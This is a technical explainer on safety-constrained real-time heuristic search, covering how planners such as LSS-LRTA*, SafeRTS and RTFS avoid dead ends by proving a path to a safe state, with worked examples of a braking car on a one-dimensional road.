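# Safety-constrained lookahead search: restricting a cost-minimising planner to options with a proven way to safety

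## How a lookahead planner works and what counts as a safe state

Safety-constrained lookahead search is a method of planning under time pressure. The planner is a program that chooses actions for a robot, a vehicle or a simulated agent. It explores a limited number of future situations, looks for those from which it can find a way to safety, and commits to the lowest-cost option that has one. The method grew out of heuristic search, a branch of artificial intelligence that uses cost estimates to find paths through very large networks of possible situations. *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) introduced much of the vocabulary used below. Robotics and control engineering have their own literature on the same problem, which uses some similar-sounding terms with different meanings.

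### States, costs and the deadline

A state describes the situation at one moment in as much detail as the planner's model contains. For a car, the state includes speed as well as position, so a car parked at a junction and a car racing through it are in different states. An action leads from one state to a successor state and has a cost, such as the time it takes. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a goal state.

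States and actions form a graph, with states as points and actions as arrows between them. For many problems, this graph is too large to write out in full; *Real-Time Planning for Robots* (Cserna, 2019) calls its size "super-astronomical". A planner therefore builds only the part it needs by expanding states. Expanding a state means generating all its successors. The frontier is the set of states that have been generated but not yet expanded.

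To decide which frontier state to expand next, the planner ranks them by the formula

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the path found so far from the present state to n, and h(n) is the heuristic, an estimate of the cost still to be paid from n to a goal. On a street grid, h can be the number of blocks to the destination, ignoring everything in the way. If n lies three blocks from the start and five from the destination, f is 8. The classic algorithm A\* keeps expanding the state with the lowest f until it reaches a goal, and if h never overestimates, the path it returns is the cheapest one.

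A\* finishes planning before anything moves. That suits offline problems, such as the one in *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026), which assumes ample time before execution begins. Gu, Ruml and colleagues explain that when a system is already moving, the planner must commit to a new action before the previous one ends, or the system is left uncontrolled. The duration of the current action is therefore the time limit for choosing the next. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air to wait for a complete route, and the robot planner in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) has a deadline of 100 milliseconds.

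Korf's *Real-Time Heuristic Search* (1988) borrowed its method from programs for chess-like games, which had always had to move before seeing the end of the game. Its planner searches to a fixed depth, computes f at the frontier, makes one move towards the lowest value, and searches again from there. Moving before the search reaches the goal makes the route longer. On the Fifteen Puzzle, a sliding-tile game on a four-by-four board, looking 22 moves ahead meant examining about 2,600 positions per move, and the solutions averaged 106 moves, compared with an average of 53 for the shortest possible solutions.

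LSS-LRTA\*, the later algorithm on which the safety-marking planners build, works in rounds. It first expands a fixed number of states in order of f. It then uses what it found at the frontier to correct the h values of those states, which keeps it from circling forever in a cul-de-sac. Finally, it commits to the path to the frontier state with the lowest f, and runs the next round of search while the machine follows that path. Beyond the frontier, the planner relies only on h, which estimates cost but not danger. Korf had already warned that one-way moves could take such a planner into a region with no route to the goal.

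### Dead ends, and states that are doomed but not yet broken

A dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. A crash is the simplest case. In *Thinking Ahead in Real-Time Search*, Nau, Kuter and Sefer (2009) use the more everyday example of a car with a flat tyre and no spare, which leaves the driver unharmed but unable to finish the trip.

A system can fail to reach its goal without causing harm. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, considers a car that has driven into a blind alley and cannot reverse out. It will never reach its destination, but it can avoid hitting anything by stopping and staying put. Planning research mostly uses "safe" to mean not in a dead end, and the car is unsafe in that sense. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025), for example, calls a policy (a rule that assigns actions to states) safe if it reaches no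 dead end. In control engineering, "safe" usually means that the system can avoid some forbidden condition for ever, so the car is safe if the forbidden condition is a collision.

Both senses are stricter than "nothing is wrong at the moment". LaValle gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. It has not yet hit anything or broken any rule, but it can no longer avoid crashing. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) distinguishes fail states, in which the failure is happening now, from unsafe states, in which no policy can guarantee avoiding a fail state. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) defines safe control using the viability kernel, the largest set of states from which a system can avoid failure for all time.

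How far the doomed region extends depends on speed. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, works it out for a vehicle on a straight line with speed v and maximum braking a. The stopping distance is

d = v² / 2a

so every position closer than d to a fixed obstacle is already lost. At 100 km/h and with braking of 8 metres per second squared, a plausible figure for a car on a dry road, d comes to about 48 metres. Halve the speed and it falls to 12. If the obstacle is itself approaching at speed w and the vehicle has no room to swerve, it must stop and then back away at least as fast as the obstacle advances, and the distance grows to (v + w)² / 2a. A planner that checks only whether its next position is free will miss all of this.

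Looking further ahead helps, but Fraichard shows that no fixed horizon is enough in general, since a collision can always lie just past it. If all other objects are stationary, a horizon as long as the vehicle's stopping time is enough, because the vehicle stays safe indefinitely once it has stopped. For moving objects, *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* concludes that permanent safety is not achievable in general, but obtains it in two special cases.

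### The safety predicate and the safety proof

A path to a known refuge can thus replace an endless lookahead. The planner identifies refuges using the safety predicate, a test that the user writes for each problem and that returns "safe" for some states and "unknown" for the rest. A driving planner's predicate might return "safe" for any state in which the car is stationary. For a pedestrian crossing a busy road, it might return "safe" for standing on the traffic island in the middle.

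*Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Gall and Ruml, 2019) uses the predicate to define two kinds of safe state. A state is explicitly safe if the predicate accepts it, and implicitly safe if the planner knows a path from it to an explicitly safe state. The 2018 paper calls both kinds "comfortable". A car moving at 50 km/h with plenty of clear road ahead is implicitly safe, and so is a pedestrian two steps from the refuge with a gap in the traffic. The path, meaning the car's braking steps or the pedestrian's two steps, is the safety proof. The proof holds only within the model, so if the model leaves out a cyclist, following the path may be fatal on the road.

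Finding such a path takes search, and the safety heuristic, written d_safe, guides it. It estimates the number of steps from a state to the nearest explicitly safe one, just as h estimates the cost to the goal. For the pedestrian it is the number of paces to the refuge. Cserna and co-workers defined a predicate and a heuristic for each of three simulated worlds:

| World | The predicate accepts | d_safe |
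|---|---|---|
| Racetrack: a car on a grid that changes speed by at most one unit per step in each direction | Speed zero | The larger of the two speed components, horizontal or vertical |
| Traffic: an agent crossing a grid full of moving obstacles | Standing in a bunker cell, which obstacles bounce off | Grid distance to the nearest bunker |
| Airspace: a craft that moves faster the higher it flies, with obstacles above altitude 1 | Altitude 0 or 1 | Altitude minus one |

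The heuristics can be wrong. For a racetrack car moving at three units per step, d_safe gives three steps to stop. This is correct unless a wall is in the way, in which case the true number may be infinite because the car may crash before it can stop.

The predicate can also be wrong, or guarantee less than its name suggests. The 2018 paper takes acceptance to mean only that a goal is likely to be reachable. On the racetrack, a stationary car can always set off again, so acceptance guarantees a route to the goal as long as obstacles do not wall the goal off. In the traffic world, obstacles could keep the agent in its bunker forever. The 2019 paper calls a predicate strong if every state it accepts has a path to a goal. Only with a strong predicate does a safety proof establish that a state is not a dead end.

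### Why the answer is "unknown" and not "unsafe"

A state is safe if at least one of its successors is safe, because the planner can choose to go there. It is a dead end only if all its successors are dead ends. One clear way to the refuge is therefore enough to show that the pedestrian is safe, but showing that she can't reach safety requires ruling out walking on, running, stopping and turning back, along with everything she might do after each of those.

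Schmalz and Jain's definitions put this in a formula. Let V(s) be 1 if trouble is unavoidable from s and 0 if it is avoidable. A fail state has V = 1, and for every other state

V(s) = min over actions a of [ max over possible outcomes s′ of a of V(s′) ]

When each action has only one possible outcome, the inner maximum is unnecessary, and V(s) is the lowest value among the successors. V(s) is therefore 0 if any successor has value 0, and 1 only if every successor has value 1.

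A search for a safety proof can therefore end in three ways. If the planner finds an explicitly safe state, the starting state is safe. If it expands every descendant without finding one, it can reject the starting state as unsafe. If its search budget runs out first, the starting state could be either. This last outcome is common under a deadline, and a planner that had to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" would have to guess. LaValle knew of no practical way, even offline, to determine accurately whether a state lies in the region of inevitable collision.

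Recent experiments partly support this argument. Schmalz and Jain tried to compute the whole unsafe region by starting from the fail states and working backwards. This method is fast in theory, since its running time is proportional to the number of transitions in the graph, but it ran out of memory on their benchmarks because there were exponentially many fail states to list. A compressed representation also ran out of memory. Another method, which started from one candidate policy and repaired it wherever it was unsafe, settled almost all cases within a second. But those cases included unsafe states, which the program often identified without searching deeply.

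The Airspace measurements show the same pattern. At altitude 10, Cserna and colleagues found that 70 per cent of states were safe. A successful proof took 18 expansions on average and a failed one only 3, since a craft about to hit something has few options left to check. They also note that in the worst case, such as when the only safe states are the goals, proving safety is as hard as the original planning problem. So refuting a state does not always take more work than proving one safe. The case for a predicate that recognises good states depends more on how the labels spread. A "safe" label extends back to every state that leads to the labelled one, while a "dead end" label stops at the first state with another way out.

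In some problems, a planner can also establish that a state is unsafe. Nau and colleagues call a problem k-safe if no path from an unsolvable state can run for more than k steps without revisiting a state, so looking k steps ahead exposes every bad choice. On a racetrack, a state is unsolvable only if the vehicle is going too fast to stop, and the size of the grid limits its speed. For an n-by-n grid, they derive k = ½ + √(¼ + 2n), which gives 5 for a ten-by-ten grid. The bound depends on knowing the map and its physics, and many problems don't provide that information.

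### Pruning and marking

A planner can use knowledge of bad states to prune them, or knowledge of good states to mark them. In pruning, a dead-end detector examines each state as the search generates it and deletes those it recognises as dead ends. Assigning them an infinite h, as Nau and colleagues do, has much the same effect. The planner then chooses among the remaining states by cost alone. In marking, the planner keeps every state but labels those that the predicate accepts, passes the label back to their predecessors, and then prefers actions that lead to a labelled state.

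If a detector misses a dead end, the planner may choose it, because it stays among the candidates and may well look like the best one. When a predicate misses a safe state, the planner passes over an option that was fine. Missed states therefore tend to slow the planner down under marking but make it less safe under pruning, though this holds only if the planner rejects unlabelled options and the predicate does not label unsafe states as safe. Cserna and colleagues note that if the predicate recognises very few states, any algorithm will struggle to stay safe and still make progress. A planner can use both methods, and their 2018 paper assumes that any available detector has already done its pruning before marking begins.

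### Where the check sits

The check can be part of the search, as in SafeRTS, the main planner of the 2018 paper. If the planner finds no proof of safety for a promising branch, it can then use its remaining expansions to explore another.

The safety check can also sit outside the decision-maker, between the choice of an action and its execution. Shields and safety filters work this way. They don't depend on how the action was chosen, so the decision-maker may be a search algorithm or a neural network. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a filter that computes the state to which the proposed action would lead. If a prepared backup policy could still bring the system from there to a set of states where it can remain without failing, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*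 (2021), an introduction to such filters, also uses the terms explicit and implicit safety, but there "explicit" means that a formula describes the safe set and "implicit" means that the filter tests a single state by simulating forward from it.

The last place to check safety is after the search, on the finished trajectory. The search itself is unrestricted, and a separate test determines whether the machine may carry out the result. Runtime verification of driving plans works this way. *SCOPE* (2026), a path planner for robots in unknown space, shows why it is useful to treat the two stages separately. A round of its search may end with a certified action, report failure, or run out of budget before finishing, and its safety analysis deals with the execution of certified output. A moving machine can't just wait when a plan fails the test, so this kind of verifier needs an earlier approved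 plan or a stopping manoeuvre to fall back on.

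## Why minimising cost alone can lead into a dead end

LSS-LRTA\* (Local Search Space Learning Real-Time A\*) has no safety check during or after the search. Koenig and Sun (2009) developed it in *Comparing Real-Time and Incremental Heuristic Search for Real-Time Situated Agents* for computer game characters, which see only the terrain around them and must respond quickly when a player picks a destination. They found that it could outperform D\* Lite, an incremental search method, when time was short or when the h values were not generally misleading. Unlike a game character, which can usually walk back after a wrong turn, a car that is going too fast to stop can't undo its last acceleration.

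### One round of LSS-LRTA\*

Each round has three stages: lookahead, learning and commitment. The deadline determines how many states the planner can expand in the lookahead. For example, a computer that manages 100 expansions per second can expand 10 states within a deadline of 0.1 seconds (Wild Thomas and Ruml, 2025, *Real-time Cost-algebraic Heuristic Search*). The expanded states form the local search space that gives the algorithm its name.

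In the learning stage, the planner replaces the h value of every expanded state p:

h(p) ← min over successors c of p of [ cost(p, c) + h(c) ]

The learning step starts at the frontier and works inwards, so cost estimates from the edge of the search reach the states in the middle. Wild Thomas and Ruml give an example on a four-by-four grid. One cell is one diagonal move from the goal, so its estimated cost to the goal, h, starts at 1.4, but an obstacle blocks that move. After ten expansions and one round of learning, its h is 7.4, the length of the detour.

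Kiesel, Burns and Ruml (2015), in *Achieving Goals Quickly Using Real-time Search*, questioned the last stage, in which the planner commits to the whole path to the best frontier state. On 25 mazes from a platform game, a planner that took one action at a time reached the goal sooner than one that followed the whole path, probably because the latter committed to many actions after very little search. A third version, which followed the whole path but kept searching while the machine travelled along it, also beat the original whole-path planner. Cserna and colleagues used this third version in their 2018 experiments, where it consistently did better than taking one action at a time.

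None of these versions examines states beyond the frontier, so the search doesn't establish whether the frontier states have any successors. Cserna and colleagues point out that a dead end may lie just past the frontier, and the planner may still commit to the state immediately before it.

### A car that brakes too late

For example, suppose a car drives along a row of cells, starting from rest at cell 0. At each step its speed can rise by one, fall by one or stay the same, and the car then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. There is a wall beyond cell 10. Cell 10 has an exit, but the car can take it only at rest.

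By accelerating at every step, the car reaches cell 6 at speed 3. It can now choose speed 4, 3 or 2. Every step costs 1, and h is the number of cells left divided by 4, the highest speed the car could reach on this road. If the car then brakes as hard as it can from speed v, it travels another

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

cells before it stops.

| Speed chosen | Cell reached | f | Cell where full braking would stop the car |
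|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1.00 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.25 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.50 | 9 |

Only the last option avoids the wall, but it has the worst f, so a one-step search picks cell 10 and the car crashes on the next move.

A two-step search finds that the first two options have no successors and discards them. From cell 8 at speed 2, the car can move to cell 9 at speed 1 or to cell 10 at speed 2. Cell 10 has the lower f, so a planner that executes its whole path takes the car there. From cell 10, the car can slow only to speed 1, which takes it into the wall. If the planner had executed only the first step and searched again from cell 8, it would have detected the problem in time.

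With three steps of lookahead, the search also rules out cell 10 at speed 2. It commits to a path through cells 8 and 9 that ends in cell 10 at speed 1, and one more step brings the car to rest at the exit.

LSS-LRTA\* measures lookahead in expansions rather than steps, which makes the outcome less regular. With a budget of one or two expansions per round, the car crashes. With three, it reaches the exit, because the search has used its budget on the two hopeless options and only cell 8 is left. With four, it crashes again, because the fourth expansion generates the state at cell 10 with speed 2. With five or more, it is safe. Extra search can therefore make the result worse when the planner accepts any unexpanded state as a target.

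Three steps are enough on this road because the car is slow. A car at speed 10 with 44 free cells ahead cannot avoid a crash, because it needs 45 to stop, but under full braking it hits the wall only on the ninth step. A search eight steps deep would still find a frontier state that looked fine. A car at speed v with one cell too few crashes on step v − 1, so any fixed search depth is too shallow at some speed. A map that limits speed also limits the depth needed, which is why Nau and co-workers could derive a bound for the racetrack. But on a two-dimensional track the car has nine possible speed changes at each step, so even their five steps for a ten-by-ten grid allow up to 59,049 sequences, although many of them end in the same state.

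### Heuristics that favour speed

In the example, the lower a state's f, the longer its stopping distance. This is because when every step costs the same, all states that the car can reach in a given number of steps have the same g, so f ranks them by h alone. The state with the lowest h is nearest the goal, and the car that has got nearest in the same time has usually been going fastest.

Cserna and colleagues describe their racetrack heuristic as "inherently dangerous". It divides the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal by estimates of the highest speed the car could reach in each direction, then takes the larger result. The heuristic is good by the usual standard because it never overestimates the cost. But meeting that standard doesn't keep the planner out of dead ends, because the true cost from a dead end is infinite and any finite number is an underestimate.

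Their Airspace world shows how quickly the danger grows. A craft at altitude a moves a cells per step, and each cell has a 5 per cent chance of containing an obstacle. If the craft keeps its altitude, the chance of hitting something in one step is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵃ

which is about 14 per cent at altitude 3 and 62 per cent at altitude 19. Cserna and colleagues found that the share of safe states fell from 95 to 6 per cent between those altitudes. Staying low is no answer either, at least for a planner that has somewhere to be. A perfect planner would average a speed of 13, and at altitude 13 only about half of the states are safe. It has to go where the dangerous states are and pick out the others.

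In the traffic world, the danger comes from obstacles that move into the agent's path rather than from speed. The agent never moves more than one cell at a time, so h, the grid distance to the goal, does not favour fast states.

More accurate cost estimates don't solve the problem. Kiesel and colleagues correct h for its tendency to be too low, using

f̂(n) = g(n) + h(n) + d(n) · ε

where d(n) is the estimated number of steps to the goal and ε is the average error per step. They measure ε as the difference in f between each expanded state and its best successor. The correction made planners considerably faster in several of their tests. But on the braking road, the state at cell 6 has an f of 1, and so does its best-looking successor, cell 10 at speed 4. A one-step search therefore measures an error of zero just before the crash.

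### Learning requires a second chance

In many problems, LSS-LRTA\* recovers by learning from its mistakes. Wild Thomas and Ruml describe a planner with a budget of one expansion that moves back and forth between two states, A and B. Both look close to the goal, while the real way out of A has a high h value, k. On each visit, the planner raises the estimate of the state it is in. After about k/2 updates of A, the way out looks better and the planner takes it. The planner has to repeat the mistake until its estimated cost is high enough, so this method works only if the planner can return to the state where it went wrong.

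The car can't do this. When it arrives at cell 10 at speed 4, the next search finds no successors and the frontier is empty. In the pseudocode of Wild Thomas and Ruml, the program then stops and correctly reports a dead end, but one action too late.

The same difficulty affects machine learning more widely. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) argues that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error. But a car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. In the paper's example, a learner faces two untried actions, one of which leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. With no other information, the learner can't tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

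Some work avoids this by periodically resetting the learner. Other work judges the learner only on how well it acts from its current state, so a learner stuck in the bad state counts as a success because nothing it does there matters. Plaut and colleagues instead let the learner ask a mentor for help. Under their assumptions, the learner's rate of questions and its average shortfall compared with the mentor both approach zero over time. In an earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show why those assumptions matter by proving that, in general, any algorithm must either keep asking or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

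A lookahead planner is in a better position than these learners because its model lets it try out an action without performing it. But its time is limited, and a safety predicate gives it in advance some of the information it lacks time to work out, much as a mentor would.

### Large penalties and hard constraints

A planner that minimises cost with a large penalty on bad states can still commit to a bad state it has not yet penalised. LSS-LRTA\* already uses an extreme form of this penalty. In the version that Cserna and colleagues tested, a state with no successors gets an infinite h. With a budget of two expansions, the search puts an infinite penalty on cell 10 at speed 4, then commits to cell 9 at speed 3, which is equally hopeless. A bigger penalty would not change that choice, because the search has not expanded cell 9 at speed 3 and so has given it no penalty.

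The learning rule adds to the difficulty because it takes the minimum over all successors, so a penalty reaches a state only when every successor has one. For the car at speed 10 with 44 free cells, the search would have to follow every sequence of speed changes into the wall before the penalty reached the car's current state. Until then, a single unexamined descendant is enough to keep h low.

One could penalise a quantity that is always available to the planner, such as speed. On the braking road, each extra unit of speed lowers f by 0.25, so a penalty of more than 0.25 per unit reverses the order in the table and prevents the crash. With a smaller penalty, the car would still crash. But extra speed lowers f by the same amount everywhere on the road, so a penalty large enough to prevent the crash would also make a one-step planner choose the lowest available speed at every step, including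 at the start, where there is nothing to hit.

Even when the search does recognise a bad state, a finite penalty can be outweighed. Suppose the penalty is 100. A branch with an f of 20 that leads into a known dead end then scores 120, and it beats a safe branch with an f of 130. A hard constraint removes the first branch before the planner compares any costs, so no saving can bring it back. On the braking road, the constraint

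v(v − 1)/2 ≤ number of free cells ahead

rules out speeds 4 and 3 at cell 6, and even a one-step search then picks the right action.

A penalty has the same effect as a constraint if it is larger than any possible difference in f between two options, the planner recognises all the bad states among them, and at least one good option remains. A smaller penalty suits harm that the user is willing to accept, such as a scuffed tyre to avoid a ten-minute delay. When outcomes are uncertain, a planner can also limit the expected total of a separate cost.

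The more important choice is how to treat states the planner knows nothing about. Pruning or penalising known dead ends still lets the planner choose these unknown states, while requiring a safety proof excludes them. The planner could also apply the large penalty to every state without a proof. It would then make the same choice as under the constraint whenever some option has a proof, and it could still rank the options when none has. The constraint alone leaves the planner with no permitted action in that case, but a moving car will do something even if the planner has not chosen an action.

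### What the completeness proofs assume

A planner is complete if it is certain to reach a goal eventually. LSS-LRTA\* has been proven complete, but the proof relies on assumptions that do not hold in the crashes above.

Wild Thomas and Ruml set them out in a general form. Their 2025 framework, CaRLA, covers many planners of the LSS-LRTA\* type, and also kinds of cost that do not add up in the ordinary way, such as the width of a route at its narrowest point. It requires the planner to update every expanded state and then move towards a frontier state with a lower h than the present one. The proof makes three assumptions about the problem:

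- every action has a positive cost;
- the number of states is finite;
- a goal is reachable from every state.

The proof that the planner reaches a goal is by contradiction. If the planner never reached one, it would have to keep returning to some set of states for ever, because there are only finitely many states. Each pass through the set raises the h values that are too low. Eventually a state outside the set looks better and the planner leaves, which contradicts the claim that it stays for ever.

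The third assumption rules out dead ends by definition, and the argument fails without it. If the planner enters a state with no successors, it stops. If it enters a closed region that has no goal, like the blind alley in LaValle's example, it can keep moving and raising its estimates, but it can't escape because there is no way out. The assumption does allow actions that can't be directly reversed. A character in a platform game who jumps off a ledge can't reverse in mid-air, but the jump does no lasting harm if there is another way back up.

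The second framework, CaRTA, changes the demands on the planner but keeps all three assumptions about the problem. In *Learning, Commitment, and Completeness in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, Wild Thomas and Ruml (2026) let the planner update only its current state but restrict more strictly where it can move. They also show that LRTA\*, one of Korf's original algorithms, is incomplete with certain heuristics when it looks more than one step ahead. Their counterexample has six cells in a row with h values 5, 1, 3, 3, 1 and 5, and goals somewhere beyond the two ends. A planner that starts in the fourth cell and looks two steps ahead calculates a total of 2 + 1 = 3 for the second cell. This equals its current h, so it learns nothing and moves to the third cell. The same calculation in the other direction then sends it back to the fourth cell, and it moves between the two forever. Wild Thomas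 and Ruml fix this by using the highest estimate along the chosen path instead of only the one at its end. The repaired algorithm is complete, again provided that a goal is reachable from every state.

Benchmark designers have made the same assumption. When Kiesel and colleagues introduced the traffic world, their grids had 100 by 100 cells and 5,000 obstacles, so collisions were a constant possibility. They sent an agent that hit an obstacle back to its starting position, explicitly to remove dead ends, so a collision only delayed the agent. Cserna and colleagues later made collisions in the traffic world final, and LSS-LRTA\* could no longer keep the agent safe, even with 1,000 expansions per action.

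## How planners search for safety as well as for the goal

LSS-LRTA\* spends every expansion on the state with the lowest f, so it finds out about safety only by accident. The planners that Cserna and colleagues built in 2018 keep its learning rule but use some of their expansions to look for refuges, and they take safety into account when they choose where to go. All of them follow one scheme, which the paper calls conservative search:

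1. Expand states, starting from the present one, and apply the safety predicate to every state the search generates.
2. Mark every known predecessor of a safe state as safe, then the predecessors of those, and so on back to the present state.
3. If an action leads to a marked state, commit to such an action.

The second step follows all known predecessors, including those that the search did not use to reach the refuge. If the planner knows two states that lead to a traffic island in one pace, it marks both. Marking needs no further expansions because it only passes labels back along transitions that the planner has already generated.

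The scheme does not specify which states to expand, though this choice determines whether the planner finds anything to mark. It also does not specify what to do when no action is marked.

### Looking in every direction, or only taking notes

Simple safe search begins each round with a breadth-first search, which ignores cost and examines every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on. This search stops when it generates a safe state or reaches a fixed depth k, which Cserna and co-workers arbitrarily set to 10. The planner then uses the rest of its budget to expand states in order of f, starting from the breadth-first search's frontier.

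This is thorough but can take a lot of computation. For a racetrack car at speed 3, with nine speed changes to try at each step, the breadth-first search may expand up to 1 + 9 + 81 = 91 states before it generates a stationary one. The result may also be of little use, because the search stops at the first safe state and so may show that the car can brake now without showing that it could still brake after accelerating. In the traffic world, an agent in a bunker can stay there, so the breadth-first stage ends after the first expansion, which generates a safe state.

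At the other extreme, S0 runs the ordinary search in order of f and applies the predicate to the states it encounters. This adds almost no work, but on a racetrack the cost search favours speed and so leads away from the stationary states that S0 needs to find. In the experiments, S0 did better than LSS-LRTA\* but could not reliably keep the agent safe.

### SafeRTS

SafeRTS looks for safety deliberately, but only from states that it might want to visit. It divides each round into alternating stages of exploration and proof, both limited to b expansions:

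1. Set b to 10.
2. Expand b states in order of f, as A\* does.
3. Take the frontier state with the lowest f, choosing the one with the lower h if two are equal. Start a second search from it that always expands the state with the lowest d_safe.
4. End the second search when it finds a state already known to be safe, or after b expansions.
5. After a success, label every state on the proof as safe and set b back to 10. After a failure, double b.
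6. Return to step 2 unless the budget for the round has run out.

The planner then updates its h values as LSS-LRTA\* does, passes the safety labels back to all known ancestors and commits.

The safety heuristic avoids most of the expansions that the breadth-first search makes. For a car at speed 3 on a clear track, the second search expands one state each at speeds 3, 2 and 1, and then reaches a stationary state. That takes three expansions, while simple safe search may need 91.

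The second search keeps its own tree and frontier. It looks for the quickest way to a refuge and ignores cost, so it may reach a state by a roundabout route. If the planner added that state to the main tree, the inflated g value could distort the learning stage.

If a proof attempt runs out of expansions, the planner still doesn't know whether the candidate has a path to safety, so it doubles b. This allows a longer proof next time and gives exploration more expansions to find a better candidate. The next attempt usually starts from a different state, because exploration has moved the frontier in the meantime. A proof may finish early, but an exploration stage normally uses its full allowance, so exploration gets at least half of all expansions.

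### Choosing among the safe states

Cserna and colleagues tried two commitment rules. Suppose a search from state S has produced the two branches below. A\* has expanded S, C, D, E and B, in that order, and A and F are on the frontier. C is a refuge. The planner has proved that B is safe, so E is safe too.

| Branch | One step from S | Two steps | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | C: f = 8, safe | D: f = 9, unknown | A: f = 11, unknown |
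| Lower | E: f = 9, safe | B: f = 10, safe | F: f = 12, unknown |

Under the "safe-toward-best" rule, the planner starts with the frontier state that has the lowest f, which is A. It searches the path from S to A for the deepest safe state, which is C, and commits to the single step to C. If the upper branch had contained no safe state, the planner would have moved on to F and committed to the two steps to B.

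Under "best-safe", the planner commits to B, the safe state that A\* expanded most recently on any branch. The reasoning is that A\* expands the most promising state first, so B was the last safe state to look like the best option.

The first rule keeps open the direction with the best estimate. The next round starts at C with a fresh search budget and may well prove D or A safe. The way past C may also turn out to be blocked, in which case the agent is unharmed but has wasted a step. The second rule gives up the better estimate on the upper branch and gains two steps of safe progress. In the experiments, SafeRTS did slightly better with safe-toward-best, but its completeness proof requires best-safe.

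If there is no safe state to commit to, simple safe search goes where LSS-LRTA\* would have gone, despite the risk. (The printed 2018 paper names S0 at this point, which Cserna corrects in his dissertation.) SafeRTS instead looks for an identity action, one that leads back to the same state. A stationary racetrack car has one, since it can choose not to accelerate. If SafeRTS finds one, it keeps its search tree and adds to it in the next round, so each round of waiting lets it search further ahead.

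A moving car has no identity action. Strictly, an agent in a traffic-world bunker has none either, because the state includes the positions of the obstacles, which move while the agent waits. In its pseudocode, SafeRTS ends the run and reports that no safe path is available when it finds neither a safe state nor an identity action.

### Explore first, prove afterwards

Cserna and colleagues (2019) criticise SafeRTS for trying to prove states safe too early. A state on the frontier after ten expansions may lie deep inside the explored region after fifty, when the planner could prove it safe with less computation.

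Suppose that the shortest way to a refuge from x, a state inside the explored region, leads through y, a frontier state beyond it. A proof that starts at y has fewer steps than one that starts at x, and it also establishes that x is safe, because the planner passes the safety label from y back to x. If the refuge lies inside the explored region, marking alone connects x to it, without a proof search. Waiting until exploration has finished to search for proofs therefore produces the same labels with less work, or at worst the same amount.

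The Real-time Framework for Safety, or RTFS, turns this into a fixed order of work. In each round, the planner

1. divides its budget between exploration and safety according to a chosen ratio;
2. spends the whole exploration share on building the search tree;
3. spends the safety share on proofs from frontier states;
4. passes h values back through the tree;
5. removes states that it has found to be dead ends, along with any state whose successors are all dead ends;
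6. marks every state that has a safe successor;
7. selects a safe target and commits to the path that leads there.

The planner carries any expansions left over at the end into the next round. If the system doesn't allow that, the planner divides them in the same ratio and runs another stage of exploration and proof.

To compare the two methods, Cserna and colleagues set up a version called RTFS-0 that resembles SafeRTS as closely as possible. It explores with A\*, splits the budget equally between exploration and safety proofs, starts its proofs from the frontier state with the lowest f, and commits by safe-toward-best. Its proofs are limited only by what remains of the safety half of the budget.

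Proof lengths in the Airspace world show what difference this can make. At altitude 13, a successful proof took 32 expansions on average. If SafeRTS has 100 expansions per round and each proof attempt reaches its limit without succeeding, its stages last 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 expansions. The round therefore ends just as the limit has become high enough for a proof of 32 expansions. RTFS-0 has 50 expansions for its first attempt. At altitude 7, where proofs averaged 10 expansions, SafeRTS's starting limit is often high enough, so RTFS-0 has a smaller advantage.

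The argument for late proofs has a gap, because it compares x with the frontier state y that lies on the way to the refuge, while RTFS-0 begins with the frontier state that has the lowest f, which may not be y. On a racetrack, the vehicle in that lowest-f state is likely to be moving fast and far from any stopping point. A long, unsuccessful attempt to prove the state safe could also use up the whole safety share, which the stage limits of SafeRTS would prevent. This risk was small in Airspace, where failed proofs averaged no more than 14 expansions at any altitude. Cserna and co-workers describe the division of effort among proofs as "highly non-trivial", because the planner often can't tell when to abandon one attempt and try another. SafeRTS also collects proofs throughout the round, so it suits a planner that doesn't know exactly when it will have to act.

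Users can also replace parts of RTFS, for example by using weighted A\*, which multiplies h by a number greater than one and so makes the search tree narrower and deeper. A proof at the end of a long branch then labels many ancestors at once. With a higher exploration ratio, the planner uses more of its budget for exploration, so it searches further towards the goal but completes fewer proofs. The best ratio depends on the budget and on how far away the refuges are.

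### The braking car with a safety proof

On the braking road, LSS-LRTA\* with four expansions sent the car from cell 6 to cell 10 at speed 2, where it could no longer stop. RTFS-0 with a budget of eight expansions uses the first four on the same states, leaving four for proofs. As on the racetrack, d_safe is the car's speed.

| Expansion | State | f | d_safe | What the search finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
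| 1, exploration | Cell 6, speed 3 | 1.00 | 3 | The three options for the next step |
| 2, exploration | Cell 10, speed 4 | 1.00 | 4 | No successors |
| 3, exploration | Cell 9, speed 3 | 1.25 | 3 | No successors |
| 4, exploration | Cell 8, speed 2 | 1.50 | 2 | Cell 10 at speed 2 and cell 9 at speed 1 |
| 5, proof | Cell 10, speed 2 | 2.00 | 2 | No successors, so a dead end |
| 6, proof | Cell 9, speed 1 | 2.25 | 1 | Cell 9 at speed 0, which the predicate accepts |

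The fifth expansion changes the outcome. RTFS-0 first considers the same state that LSS-LRTA\* chose, but the proof attempt shows that it is a dead end, so the planner removes it. The planner then finds a one-step proof that the next candidate, cell 9 at speed 1, is safe. It passes the safe label back to cell 8 at speed 2 and to the car's present state, then commits to braking through cell 8 to cell 9. Two expansions remain for the next round, in which the car rolls on to cell 10 and stops at the exit.

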